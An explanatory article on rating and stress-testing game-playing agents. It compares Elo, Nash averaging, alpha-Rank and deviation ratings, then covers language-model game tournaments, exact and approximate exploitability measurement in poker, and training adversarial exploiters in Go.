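### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

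The Elo system, which is widespread in chess and Go, gives each player $i$ a single number, $r_i$, and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula written with strengths $\gamma_i$ instead of ratings $r_i$. If $r_i=400\log_{10}\gamma_i$, then player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. The original Elo system adjusts the ratings after every game, whereas researchers who use Bradley-Terry normally fit all the ratings at once to a finished set of games. A draw usually counts as half a win.

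The formula assumes the game is transitive. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A must beat C four times for every loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can exactly reproduce a table of win rates only if the odds multiply in this way for every three agents.

Their example of Elo failing comes from Go. A version of DeepMind's AlphaGo with a policy network beat the program Zen in every game. Zen beat a version with a value network in 60% of games, and the value-network version beat the policy-network version in 70%. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. They predicted that the policy-network version would win 59% of its games against the value-network version, but it won 30%.

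Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each agent two extra numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and adds $a_ib_j-b_ia_j$ to the rating difference. This term can represent a cycle, and the formula predicted the right winner in all three pairings when it was included. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of agents.

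### Adding a second rock player

Suppose that three players enter a tournament, and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three have an average win rate of one half. Then a second rock player enters. The table shows each row player's win rate:

| | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
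| Rock 1 | – | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rock 2 | 1/2 | – | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 2/3 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1/3 |

Paper's average has risen to two thirds and scissors' has fallen to one third, though no player has changed its strategy. With nine rock players, paper's average would be 90%.

Elo has the same problem. When every pair has played equally often, the fitted ratings match each agent's expected total wins to its actual total, so Elo ranks agents by average win rate. In this example, paper is rated 92 points above the rock players, and scissors is rated 92 points below them. The formula therefore predicts that paper will beat scissors in 74% of games, but paper loses every game.

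Copies can get into a real tournament without anyone intending to distort the ranking. The 43 rock-paper-scissors bots include several near-copies, training runs produce many similar frozen agents, and a company may enter several versions of one language model.

Rankings also depend on how much the margin of victory counts. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents that play the card game Exploding Kittens, ranks agents by Bradley-Terry and also by match record, which treats all the games between two agents as one match. Suppose that agent A wins 95% of its games against each of two weak agents and 49% against agent B, while B wins 60% against each weak agent. Bradley-Terry ranks A first because A wins more games, but the match record ranks B first because B wins all three of its matches.

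### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to make rankings insensitive to copies. It has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so suppose that the winner of each pairing wins 99% of games. Its log-odds are then 4.6 and the loser's are −4.6.
2. Treat the table as a game between two people. Each picks an agent, or a random mixture of agents, and receives the log-odds of that choice beating the other person's.
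3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (formally, the one with maximum entropy).
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

With one rock player, the equilibrium puts a weight of one third on each agent. With two, the rock players share their third and get one sixth each. Paper's score is then

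$$4.6\times\left(\tfrac16+\tfrac16\right)-4.6\times\tfrac13=0,$$

and the other three agents also score zero. A plain average of the log-odds would give paper 1.15 and scissors −1.15.

The equilibrium puts weight only on agents that the best mixture needs. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score depends only on how it does against that one. This suits a tester who expects the strongest available opposition. It can be the wrong choice for a claim about a population, because results against weaker opponents don't count. Ignoring copies can also be wrong, because if half of the players an agent will meet play rock, rock should count for half. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly objects that if a method ignores copies of a task, testers have no way to put more weight on the tasks that matter most.

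Nash averages can also jump when a result barely changes. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and C beats A in 50.5%. The three form a cycle, and all score zero. If C's win rate against A is 49.5% instead, A beats everyone and gets all the weight. B's score drops to −1.5, although B's own results are the same. Telling 50.5% from 49.5% takes tens of thousands of games, so in a smaller tournament B's position would depend partly on luck.

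### Alpha-Rank and deviation ratings

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains that Nash averaging does not extend well beyond two-player zero-sum games, because equilibria in other games are hard to compute and choose between. *α-Rank* (2019) introduces a method that uses a model of evolution to rank agents in games with any number of players.

In the simplest version, everyone in a population uses the same strategy until one member switches to another at random. The new strategy then either takes over or dies out. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) gives the probability that it takes over as

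$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta f}}{1-e^{-\alpha m\Delta f}},$$

where $m$ is the size of the population, $\Delta f$ is the new strategy's payoff advantage and $\alpha$ sets how strongly selection favors higher payoffs. When $\alpha$ is large, a better strategy almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. An exact copy has no advantage and takes over with probability $1/m$. As this process repeats, the population moves from strategy to strategy, and a strategy's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run.

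With one rock player, the population cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, and each strategy scores 0.33. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, recommends alpha-Rank because it handles such cycles and remains practical to compute in general games. But adding a copy of an agent still changes the scores. With a second rock player and a large $\alpha$, paper scores 0.4 and the other three agents score 0.2 each, because a population of scissors players now has two rock strategies that can replace it and so lasts half as long. A large $\alpha$ also makes a 51% win rate count as much as a 99% one, so noise in a close pairing can change the ranking.

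*Deviation Ratings* (2025) rates strategies in games with any number of players, and adding copies of a strategy does not change the ratings. It uses a broader kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws a strategy for every player from a joint distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which in equilibrium is zero or negative. A game can have many such equilibria, so the method selects one that makes these gains as low as possible, and the resulting ratings are unique.

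Adding a copy of a strategy, or a random mixture of existing strategies, leaves the other ratings unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings equal Nash averages apart from a constant, so they can jump in the same way. The methods compare as follows on the table with two rock players:

| Method | Each rock player | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
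| Elo (rock set to 0) | 0 | +92 | −92 |
| Alpha-Rank, large $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation ratings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these methods can correct for an opponent missing from the table. If paper were left out, all five would rank rock first. A better rating method therefore cannot turn a claim about how an agent does against the listed opponents into a claim about its worst case against any opponent.

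### Comparing two populations

Sometimes a researcher wants to compare whole groups of agents, such as the products of two training methods. Comparing the groups' average results has the same weakness as before, because copies of one agent change the average. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* defines a measure that avoids this, called relative population performance. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs to each agent in population $P$ against each agent in population $Q$. The measure is the value of the game in which one side picks a mixture $p$ of agents from $P$ and the other a mixture $q$ from $Q$:

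$$v(P,Q)=\max_p\min_q\,p^{\mathsf T}Aq.$$

Suppose that $P$ contains rock and paper and $Q$ contains rock and scissors. At equilibrium each side picks rock two thirds of the time, and $P$ wins one third of a point per round on average. Adding copies of rock to either population does not change this result.

A positive value does not mean $P$ is better in general. The population of rock and paper beats that of rock and scissors by a third of a point, but it loses to paper and scissors by the same amount, and paper and scissors lose to rock and scissors. Populations can therefore form cycles, as single agents can. The measure also assumes the group can choose its best mixture for this particular opponent, and that mixture may be much stronger than any one member.

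### The worst result against reference agents

*AlphaStar Unplugged* reports Elo ratings and a robustness score, which it defines as one minus an agent's lowest win rate against any reference agent. By that definition a lower score would be better, but the published values fit the lowest win rate itself, since AlphaStar Final, by far the strongest agent in the comparison, scores 100% and the game's built-in bot scores 3%. The paper's Elo formula also has a reversed sign, so as printed it gives the higher-rated player the lower chance of winning.

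Read as the lowest win rate, robustness is the worst score within a suite, $W_S$, measured in wins. It adds information that a single fixed opponent does not provide:

| StarCraft II agent | Win rate against built-in bot | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised, with search during play | 95% | 1578 | 50% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 1548 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned Behavior Cloning, which imitates strong human players | 95% | 1485 | 36% |

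The agent with search does as well as the imitator against the built-in bot, but it has a higher Elo rating and a better worst result. Offline Actor-Critic beats the bot most often and comes second on the other two measures. The 50% in the first row probably comes from the agent's matches against itself, since it belongs to the reference set. If so, no agent in that set can score above 50% on that measure.

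*AlphaStar Unplugged* fixes the reference agents' ratings in advance, so adding a new agent does not change them, but the new agent's rating still depends on which reference agents the researchers chose.

### How common cycles are

Elo would be good enough for most purposes if cycles were rare. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki and colleagues estimated how common they are by sorting samples of strategies into layers. They found the equilibrium mixture over the whole sample, set aside the strategies with any weight in it as the top layer, and repeated this on the rest. In a transitive game without ties, every layer would contain one strategy, so larger layers are a sign of cycles.

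In the games they sampled, the layers tended to be largest at middling skill, giving a shape like a spinning top. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, applied the same layering to data from over a billion human games on two online chess servers, also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, and found the same shape.

These results suggest that a single rating is most reliable for agents near the top of a game and least reliable for middling ones. But the results come from samples of strategies, and another sample from the same game could contain more cycles. Researchers have also found cycles among trained agents, both in the league that produced AlphaStar and among agents for Exploding Kittens. A tester can look for cycles by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the rate predicted from their ratings.

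### Tournaments between language models

Google DeepMind and the competition website Kaggle set up Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform on which language models play each other. It began with chess in 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes the original design, in which every pair of models played over a hundred matches. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the platform had added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. It ranked models by Elo in chess and by an "Equilibrium Rating" in Werewolf.

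The latest design, from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses Bradley-Terry to rank models across ten games. The paper reports 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Five of the games are board games with no hidden information, such as chess and checkers. The others are poker, bargaining, Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves) and two team games. Each game counts equally in the overall ranking, regardless of its number of matches. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

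Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking assumes a single transitive strength across all the games. A model's overall rating can therefore be a poor guide to its strength in one game. In Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines to complete squares, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest rating of the 39 models and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest. Their overall ratings imply that Carbon would win about 60% of matches against Fable, but their Dots and Boxes ratings imply that it would lose more than 99%.

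The choice of games therefore affects the ranking, as the choice of opponents does, and a suite with more games like Dots and Boxes would narrow or remove Carbon's lead. The overall order is fairly stable under other ways of combining these ten games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six alternatives, and each reversed the order of only about 3% to 4% of model pairs and kept at least four of the top five models in the top five.

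The order also changed little when the set of models changed. Between two releases, 16 new models joined and 15 of the original ones remained unchanged. Only two of the 105 pairs among those 15 swapped places. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on a few particular entrants. It is weaker evidence about how the models would do against a very different kind of player, because the new models came from the same four companies.

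Scheduling poses a less obvious risk. The system repeatedly fits ratings for each game and estimates the level of confidence in the order of each pair of models. To save money, it starts to schedule fewer matches between two models once that confidence passes 95%. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6% of the maximum number of matches, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. Overall, the models played 61.7% fewer matches than they would have on an equal schedule.

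This works well if one scale describes the models. But in the example with two rock players, the scheduler would soon rank paper above scissors with high confidence and schedule fewer matches between them, although that is the one pairing that contradicts the ranking. Paper's rating would then rise further. Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models, and it reproduced the full ranking almost exactly with 1,462 of the 6,120 matches. They did not have a complete tournament for any other game. Their simulated tournaments start from a true skill rating for each model, so the simulations do not test how the scheduler handles cycles.

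*Reevaluating openended evaluation of large language models* develops an equilibrium rating for language models that is unaffected by copies, and applies it to a large set of real comparisons between models. The rating's advantage over Bradley-Terry should be greatest in tournaments with many related entrants.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reports one such tournament. Ten language models each wrote five programs that play StarCraft: Brood War, with an hour for each program. The 50 programs played each other as well as nine bots written by people and three demonstration bots, with six games for every pair. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games and averaged the ratings of each model's five programs, which avoids rewarding one lucky attempt. Each model's score is its expected win rate against the existing bots, rescaled so that the best human-written bot gets 100.

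While writing their programs, the models could play practice games against three demonstration bots and nine bots written by people. These appear to be the same twelve bots that determine the score. If so, the benchmark measures how well a model can prepare for opponents it has already played, since none are held out.

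## Measuring the worst case in poker

Researchers first compared tournament results with worst-case results on a large scale in poker. Two-player ("heads-up") Texas hold'em is zero-sum, programs that play it can output the probability of each action in every situation, and the Annual Computer Poker Competition supplied strong agents to measure.

Each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind of half its size. Both players receive two private cards, their "holding". Five public cards follow in three stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the last bet (or check if there is none), or raise. In limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size, while in no-limit, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB/h,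 and professionals aim to win at least 50.

### How to compute a best response

Kuhn poker is small enough to do by hand. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose that the first player always bets. The second player can fold and lose 1 chip, or call and win or lose 2:

- With the king, calling always wins 2.
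- With the jack, calling always loses 2, so folding is better and loses 1.
- With the queen, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, so calling is better.

The best response therefore wins $(2-1+0)/3=1/3$ of a chip per hand. It wins the same amount from the other seat if the opponent always bets or calls there, so the opponent's exploitability is 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* gives the same figure.

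A player who could see the opponent's card would call with the queen against the jack and fold it against the king, and would win 1/2 of a chip per hand overall. A real best response can't depend on the hidden card, so it has to make the same choice in both cases. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable states an information set.

In a larger game, a program does the same calculation by walking the game tree. On the way down, it tracks the probability that the deal and the opponent's strategy lead to each state. At the end of each line of play, it multiplies the payoff by that probability. On the way back up, it adds the values at the opponent's moves and at card deals. At the best responder's moves, it totals each action's values across the states in the information set and keeps the action with the highest total. The total at the top of the tree is the best response's expected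 winnings.

This method visits every state once. Limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, so a computer that handled three billion a second would need about ten years.

### Walking the tree of public information

Johanson and colleagues reduced the calculation to about a day without approximation. Their main idea was to walk a smaller tree made of public states. A public state consists of the public cards and the betting so far.

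Each player has up to 1,326 possible holdings in a public state. The opponent can't see our cards, so their strategy is the same whichever holding we have. The ordinary walk looks up that strategy again for each of our holdings. The public walk looks it up once, passes a list of the opponent's probabilities down the tree, and returns a list of values, one for each of our holdings. At our moves, it picks the best action for each holding separately. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation 110 times faster.

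Three further changes sped up the calculation. Sorting the holdings by strength at the end of a hand and keeping running totals avoids comparing every holding with every other, and is 7.7 times faster. Treating suits as interchangeable where the rules allow shrinks the game tree by a factor of 21.5. Splitting the work into 24,570 independent pieces allows them to run in parallel. The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

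### Tournament results and exploitability

Johanson and colleagues measured over three dozen strategies. Most were their own group's, built to study design choices, but seven were entries in the 2010 competition whose programmers had agreed to help. For those seven, there are match results to set beside the exploitability:

| 2010 agent | Result against Rockhopper (mBB/h) | Exploitability (mBB/h) |
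|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the main event, but its exploitability was more than twice that of Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO won the other event, which rewarded total winnings against all entrants, and was the second most exploitable of the seven. The top five agents in the table are within 9 mBB/h of each other in match play, but their exploitabilities range from 135 to 399.

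The match results still partly predict exploitability. The two agents that lost heavily to Rockhopper were both among the three most exploitable, and the rank correlation between match results and exploitability is about 0.7 across all seven agents. Among the top five it is only 0.3, so a close match is weak evidence of which agent is less exploitable.

*Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that in 2012 Slumbot won both events and was also the least exploitable of the four agents measured that year, at 91 mBB/h.

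Even the best of these agents could lose more per hand than a professional hopes to win. Polaris, which narrowly beat professional players in 2008, switched between five strategies with exploitabilities of 227 to 264 mBB/h. The best response is computed from every probability in the strategy it plays against, and Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without that information would be unlikely to win as much.

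### Overfitting to a simplified game

Researchers built most competition agents by solving an abstraction, a simplified version of hold'em in which similar hands share one strategy. They usually used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which plays the game against itself many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. They hoped that finer abstractions would make agents less exploitable, although earlier work on a toy game had found cases where agents became more exploitable. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that exploitability fell consistently as abstractions grew.

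They also found a form of overfitting. As CFR ran longer, its strategy became steadily less exploitable in the simplified game, but in real hold'em its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Measuring exploitability only in the simplified game would have missed that rise.

One remedy is to train the simplified player against an opponent that computes best responses in the full game. The group's method for this, CFR-BR, lowered exploitability from 104 to 37 mBB/h with the same abstraction. But Johanson notes that agents trained this way tend to be weaker in direct matches.

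A much larger abstraction, which needed about two terabytes of memory, reduced exploitability to 26.6 mBB/h. The group's target for calling the game solved was 1 mBB/h, and they concluded from this result that abstractions of that size would not reach it. In 2015 they reached the target with Cepheus, a program that essentially solved limit hold'em. Cepheus took over 900 CPU years to compute and fills 11 terabytes, according to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016).

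### Local Best Response for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{14}$ in limit, which puts an exact best response out of reach. Lisý and Bowling instead wrote a program, Local Best Response (LBR), that plays ordinary hands against a bot while knowing the bot's strategy. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat all the holdings that the bot could have as equally likely.
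2. After each action $a$ by the bot, update the probability $\pi(h)$ of each holding $h$ by Bayes' rule. If the bot takes that action with probability $\sigma(a\mid h)$, then
$$\pi(h)\leftarrow\frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(a\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(a\mid h')}.$$
3. Calculate $w$, the chance of winning against those holdings if nobody bets again.
4. Score each possible action, counting a fold as zero, and take the one with the highest score.

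If the pot is $P$ and calling costs $c$, the score for calling is

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c.$$

For a raise of $b$ on top of the call, LBR looks up how often the bot would fold, $f$, and calculates its chance of winning against the holdings that would stay in, $w'$. It assumes that both players check or call from then on:

$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\right].$$

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds on the last round and the bot is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. It bets 10 with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. Once it has bet, the chance that its hand is strong is $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=75\%$. LBR has a hand that beats only the weak ones, so calling is worth $0.25\times20-0.75\times10=-2.5$ big blinds.

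Now suppose the bot folds all of its weak hands and half of its strong ones to a raise of 20. It would then fold 62.5% of the time, and LBR would lose whenever the bot stayed in. The raise is worth $0.625\times20-0.375\times30=1.25$, so LBR bluffs.

LBR's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability because LBR is a legal poker player, and no legal player can win more on average than the best response. Like a best response, LBR uses the bot's strategy but not its hidden cards. A poor assumption about future betting can make the bound too low but never too high, apart from the luck of the cards. The method needs the bot's action probabilities for every possible hand, so a tester cannot use it on a program if they can observe only its moves.

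### A bot that always calls

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on a bot that calls every bet whatever its cards. With 200 big blinds each, the best response checks until all the public cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. It does so in about half of hands and wins three quarters of those bets, which earns

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)\times200=50$$

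big blinds per hand.

When LBR could bet from the first round, it won only 34. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, because its scoring gives no value to waiting. With a 55% chance of winning, going all-in at once earns $0.55\times200-0.45\times200=20$ big blinds on average. But if the remaining public cards will turn that 55% into either 90% or 20%, with equal probability, a player who waits and bets only in the good case earns about 80 on average.

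Lisý and Bowling increased LBR's winnings by restricting when it could bet. It won 49 big blinds per hand when it had to check or call in the first two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round.

### What the test found in competition bots

In the 2016 no-limit competition, every match among the top three bots ended with a margin below 24 mBB/h. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older bots called Hyperborean. They did not test the winner. The table shows how much LBR won from each, with different restrictions on its own betting:

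| LBR's winnings (mBB/h) | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of the four competition bots could lose more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The bots lost most of that even when LBR used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the bots' simplified games almost always included. Their main weakness was therefore how they grouped holdings together, not how they handled unfamiliar bet sizes.

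Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, but *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls the margin statistically indistinguishable from a tie. LBR's best result was 3,302 against Act1 and 4,020 against Slumbot, and both papers conclude that Act1 is less exploitable. That is plausible but not proved, because these figures are only lower bounds on each bot's exploitability. The order also depends on the restrictions on LBR. When LBR could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won over three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

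### When the test finds nothing

The last row of the table shows how badly the method can fail. Full Cards plays with smaller stacks, of 100 big blinds. It does not group holdings, but its strategy covers only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. When LBR used only those bets, it lost 536 mBB/h, although a full best response limited to them wins 90 mBB/h. A tester who saw only LBR's loss might have concluded that the bot had no weakness. With more bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mBB/h from the same bot.

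Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, passed a harder version of the test. Before each action, it works out a new strategy for the current situation instead of using a stored strategy for a simplified game. It looks a limited distance ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that. LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings tried, by between 383 and 775 mBB/h, including the setting in which it had won 2,403 mBB/h from Full Cards.

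This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws of the earlier bots, but it doesn't set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues prove such a limit for an ideal version of the method, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply once DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when looking ahead, as it does to play at human speed. DeepStack also beat a pool of 33 professionals by 486 mBB/h over 44,852 hands, after an adjustment for luck. That result supports a claim about its performance against such players, who each had at most 3,000 hands to find a weakness.

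Researchers can also measure exploitability exactly on a small part of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses a version of no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call for the first two rounds, and measures exploitability from one fixed set of four public cards. The result is more precise than LBR's but applies only to that part of the game.

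### Winning more from weak players

An agent with low exploitability may win little from weak players, as the near-equilibrium program did against the poker bot A60. But a best response to one weak player can lose to everyone else. PopRL's training was one compromise between these two approaches.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a more exact compromise, the restricted Nash response. They start with a model of the opponent and imagine a modified game. With probability $p$ the opponent must play as the model does, and otherwise it may play anything. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response. It maximizes

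$$p\,u(\pi,\text{model})+(1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

At $p=0$ this gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it gives a best response to the model. For values in between, any strategy that wins more from the model must also be more exploitable, because otherwise it would score higher on this formula.

The rock-paper-scissors bot that plays 60% scissors shows what the method gains. For any $p$ between 5/9 and 5/6, the restricted Nash response plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third:

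| Strategy | Won from the biased bot, per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always rock in 2/3 of rounds, uniform random in the rest | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |

The simple mixture in the third row wins as much from the bot but is twice as exploitable. The restricted Nash response is less exploitable because scissors beats paper, which beats rock.

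Johanson reports that in poker, too, an agent can often win much more from an opponent by accepting a small increase in its own exploitability. This requires an accurate model of the opponent, but a few thousand hands leave many situations unobserved. A later method, data biased response, therefore relies more on the model in situations with more observations.

Johanson's group tried that method on a website where amateurs played for play money. Three versions of Polaris won 120 to 155 mBB/h. An agent that used data biased response, with a model built from a million earlier hands, won 341 ± 59 mBB/h, even though its abstraction was coarser than that of the 2008 Polaris. Johanson notes that this was not a controlled experiment, since different people may have played each agent.

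### AlphaExploitem

*AlphaExploitem* tries to learn this kind of exploitation during play. In sessions of up to 100 hands, the agent reads a record of its earlier hands against the current opponent. It trains against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider set of older versions, and scripted players with obvious flaws, such as raising almost every time. The test opponents include scripted players that never appear in training.

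The paper also reports the most that any player could win from each scripted opponent. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand, with the share of that maximum in brackets:

| Game and opponents | Nash player | Agent with history hidden | Agent with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, training | 0.41 (27%) | 0.54 (35%) | 1.10 (72%) |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 (28%) | 0.52 (27%) | 1.16 (60%) |
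| Kuhn, training | 0.08 (19%) | 0.09 (22%) | 0.38 (94%) |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 (19%) | 0.03 (15%) | 0.10 (49%) |

The agent wins at least twice as much as the Nash player in every row, and most of its advantage disappears when it can't see earlier hands. It is therefore adapting to its opponents, including new ones.

The paper concludes that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. The raw winnings in Leduc support this, but the new Leduc opponents are easier to exploit. The agent's share of the available winnings falls from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against new ones in Leduc, and from 94% to 49% in Kuhn, while the Nash player's share hardly changes. The researchers also chose the training settings partly by the results against the new Kuhn opponents, so those opponents were not strictly held out.

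The paper tests the agent against a Nash player but does not report the agent's exploitability. Exploitability would be harder to compute for this agent than for an ordinary Leduc player, because its play depends on earlier hands. An opponent might play badly for 20 hands to provoke a response, then exploit that response for the other 80, so a best response would have to cover the whole session.

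### Exact measurements in larger games

Until recently, researchers mostly used very small games to measure the exact exploitability of learned agents. Leduc poker has 936 information sets, few enough that an agent can do well by learning nearly perfect play in each. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact exploitability calculations for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

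Their program describes each player's strategy by the probabilities of that player's own sequences of actions, written as vectors $x$ and $y$. The expected payoff is $x^{\mathsf T}Ay$ for a fixed matrix $A$. The program finds the best response to $y$ by computing $Ay$, which gives the value of each of the first player's sequences, and working backwards to choose the best action in each information set. This form is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, and the program generates $A$ as needed instead of storing it. The calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

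Rudolph and colleagues used these games to compare seven training methods over 7,000 runs. Three were policy gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's action probabilities to raise its reward. The other four, including R-NaD, were designed for games with hidden information. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with ten new random seeds so that lucky runs in the first stage would not inflate the final results.

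None of the four specialized methods outperformed the policy gradient methods. One of them, PSRO, often produced agents with an exploitability close to 1, meaning that a best response beat them in nearly every game. Direct matches between the methods gave a similar ranking. In poker, the two measures ranked the bots differently, perhaps because the top bots had nearly equal match results, whereas the gaps between the methods here were large.

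The study also suggests why policy gradient methods had looked weak before. They did best when the coefficient on the bonus for random play was 0.05 to 0.2, much higher than the 0 to 0.01 that standard software libraries use. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are alike, that they tested only one version of each specialized method, and that exploitability was still falling when training stopped at 10 million steps.

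The learned agents were also quite exploitable. An approximate measurement put the exploitability of one policy gradient method, MMD, at about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe. A version of CFR that stores a separate strategy for every information set reached 0.0004 in the same game.

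## Training an exploiter where the worst case cannot be computed

An exact best-response calculation has to cover every decision in a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, far too many for such a calculation. A tester can instead train an opponent to approximate the best response. In Go, an opponent trained this way won nearly every game against a program much stronger than any human, even though amateurs can beat that opponent.

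### How to run and report the test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent, including its settings and the amount of search it does before each move.
2. Decide what the exploiter may know about the agent.
3. Train the exploiter only to beat this agent, using any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Choose one version of the exploiter, then measure its win rate in fresh games.

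Suppose that a win pays 1 point and a loss costs 1, that there are no draws, and that the players swap sides so the value of the game is zero. If the exploiter wins a share $q$ of its games, then

$$E(\pi)\ge 2q-1.$$

If an exploiter wins 97% of its games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A 50% win rate is uninformative by itself, since an exact copy of the agent would achieve it.

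An exploiter may fail because the agent has no serious weakness, or because the exploiter trained too briefly, used an unsuitable algorithm or settled on a poor strategy. The exploiter Local Best Response lost to the poker bot Full Cards because of its own shortcomings.

An exploiter's win rate should be reported with the compute used to train it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) defines training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the agent at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the agent. The compute used to train a successful exploiter is only an upper limit on this amount, because another exploiter may need less. The agent's own training compute is a useful comparison, because the same amount can train an equally strong player that wins half the games without finding a weakness.

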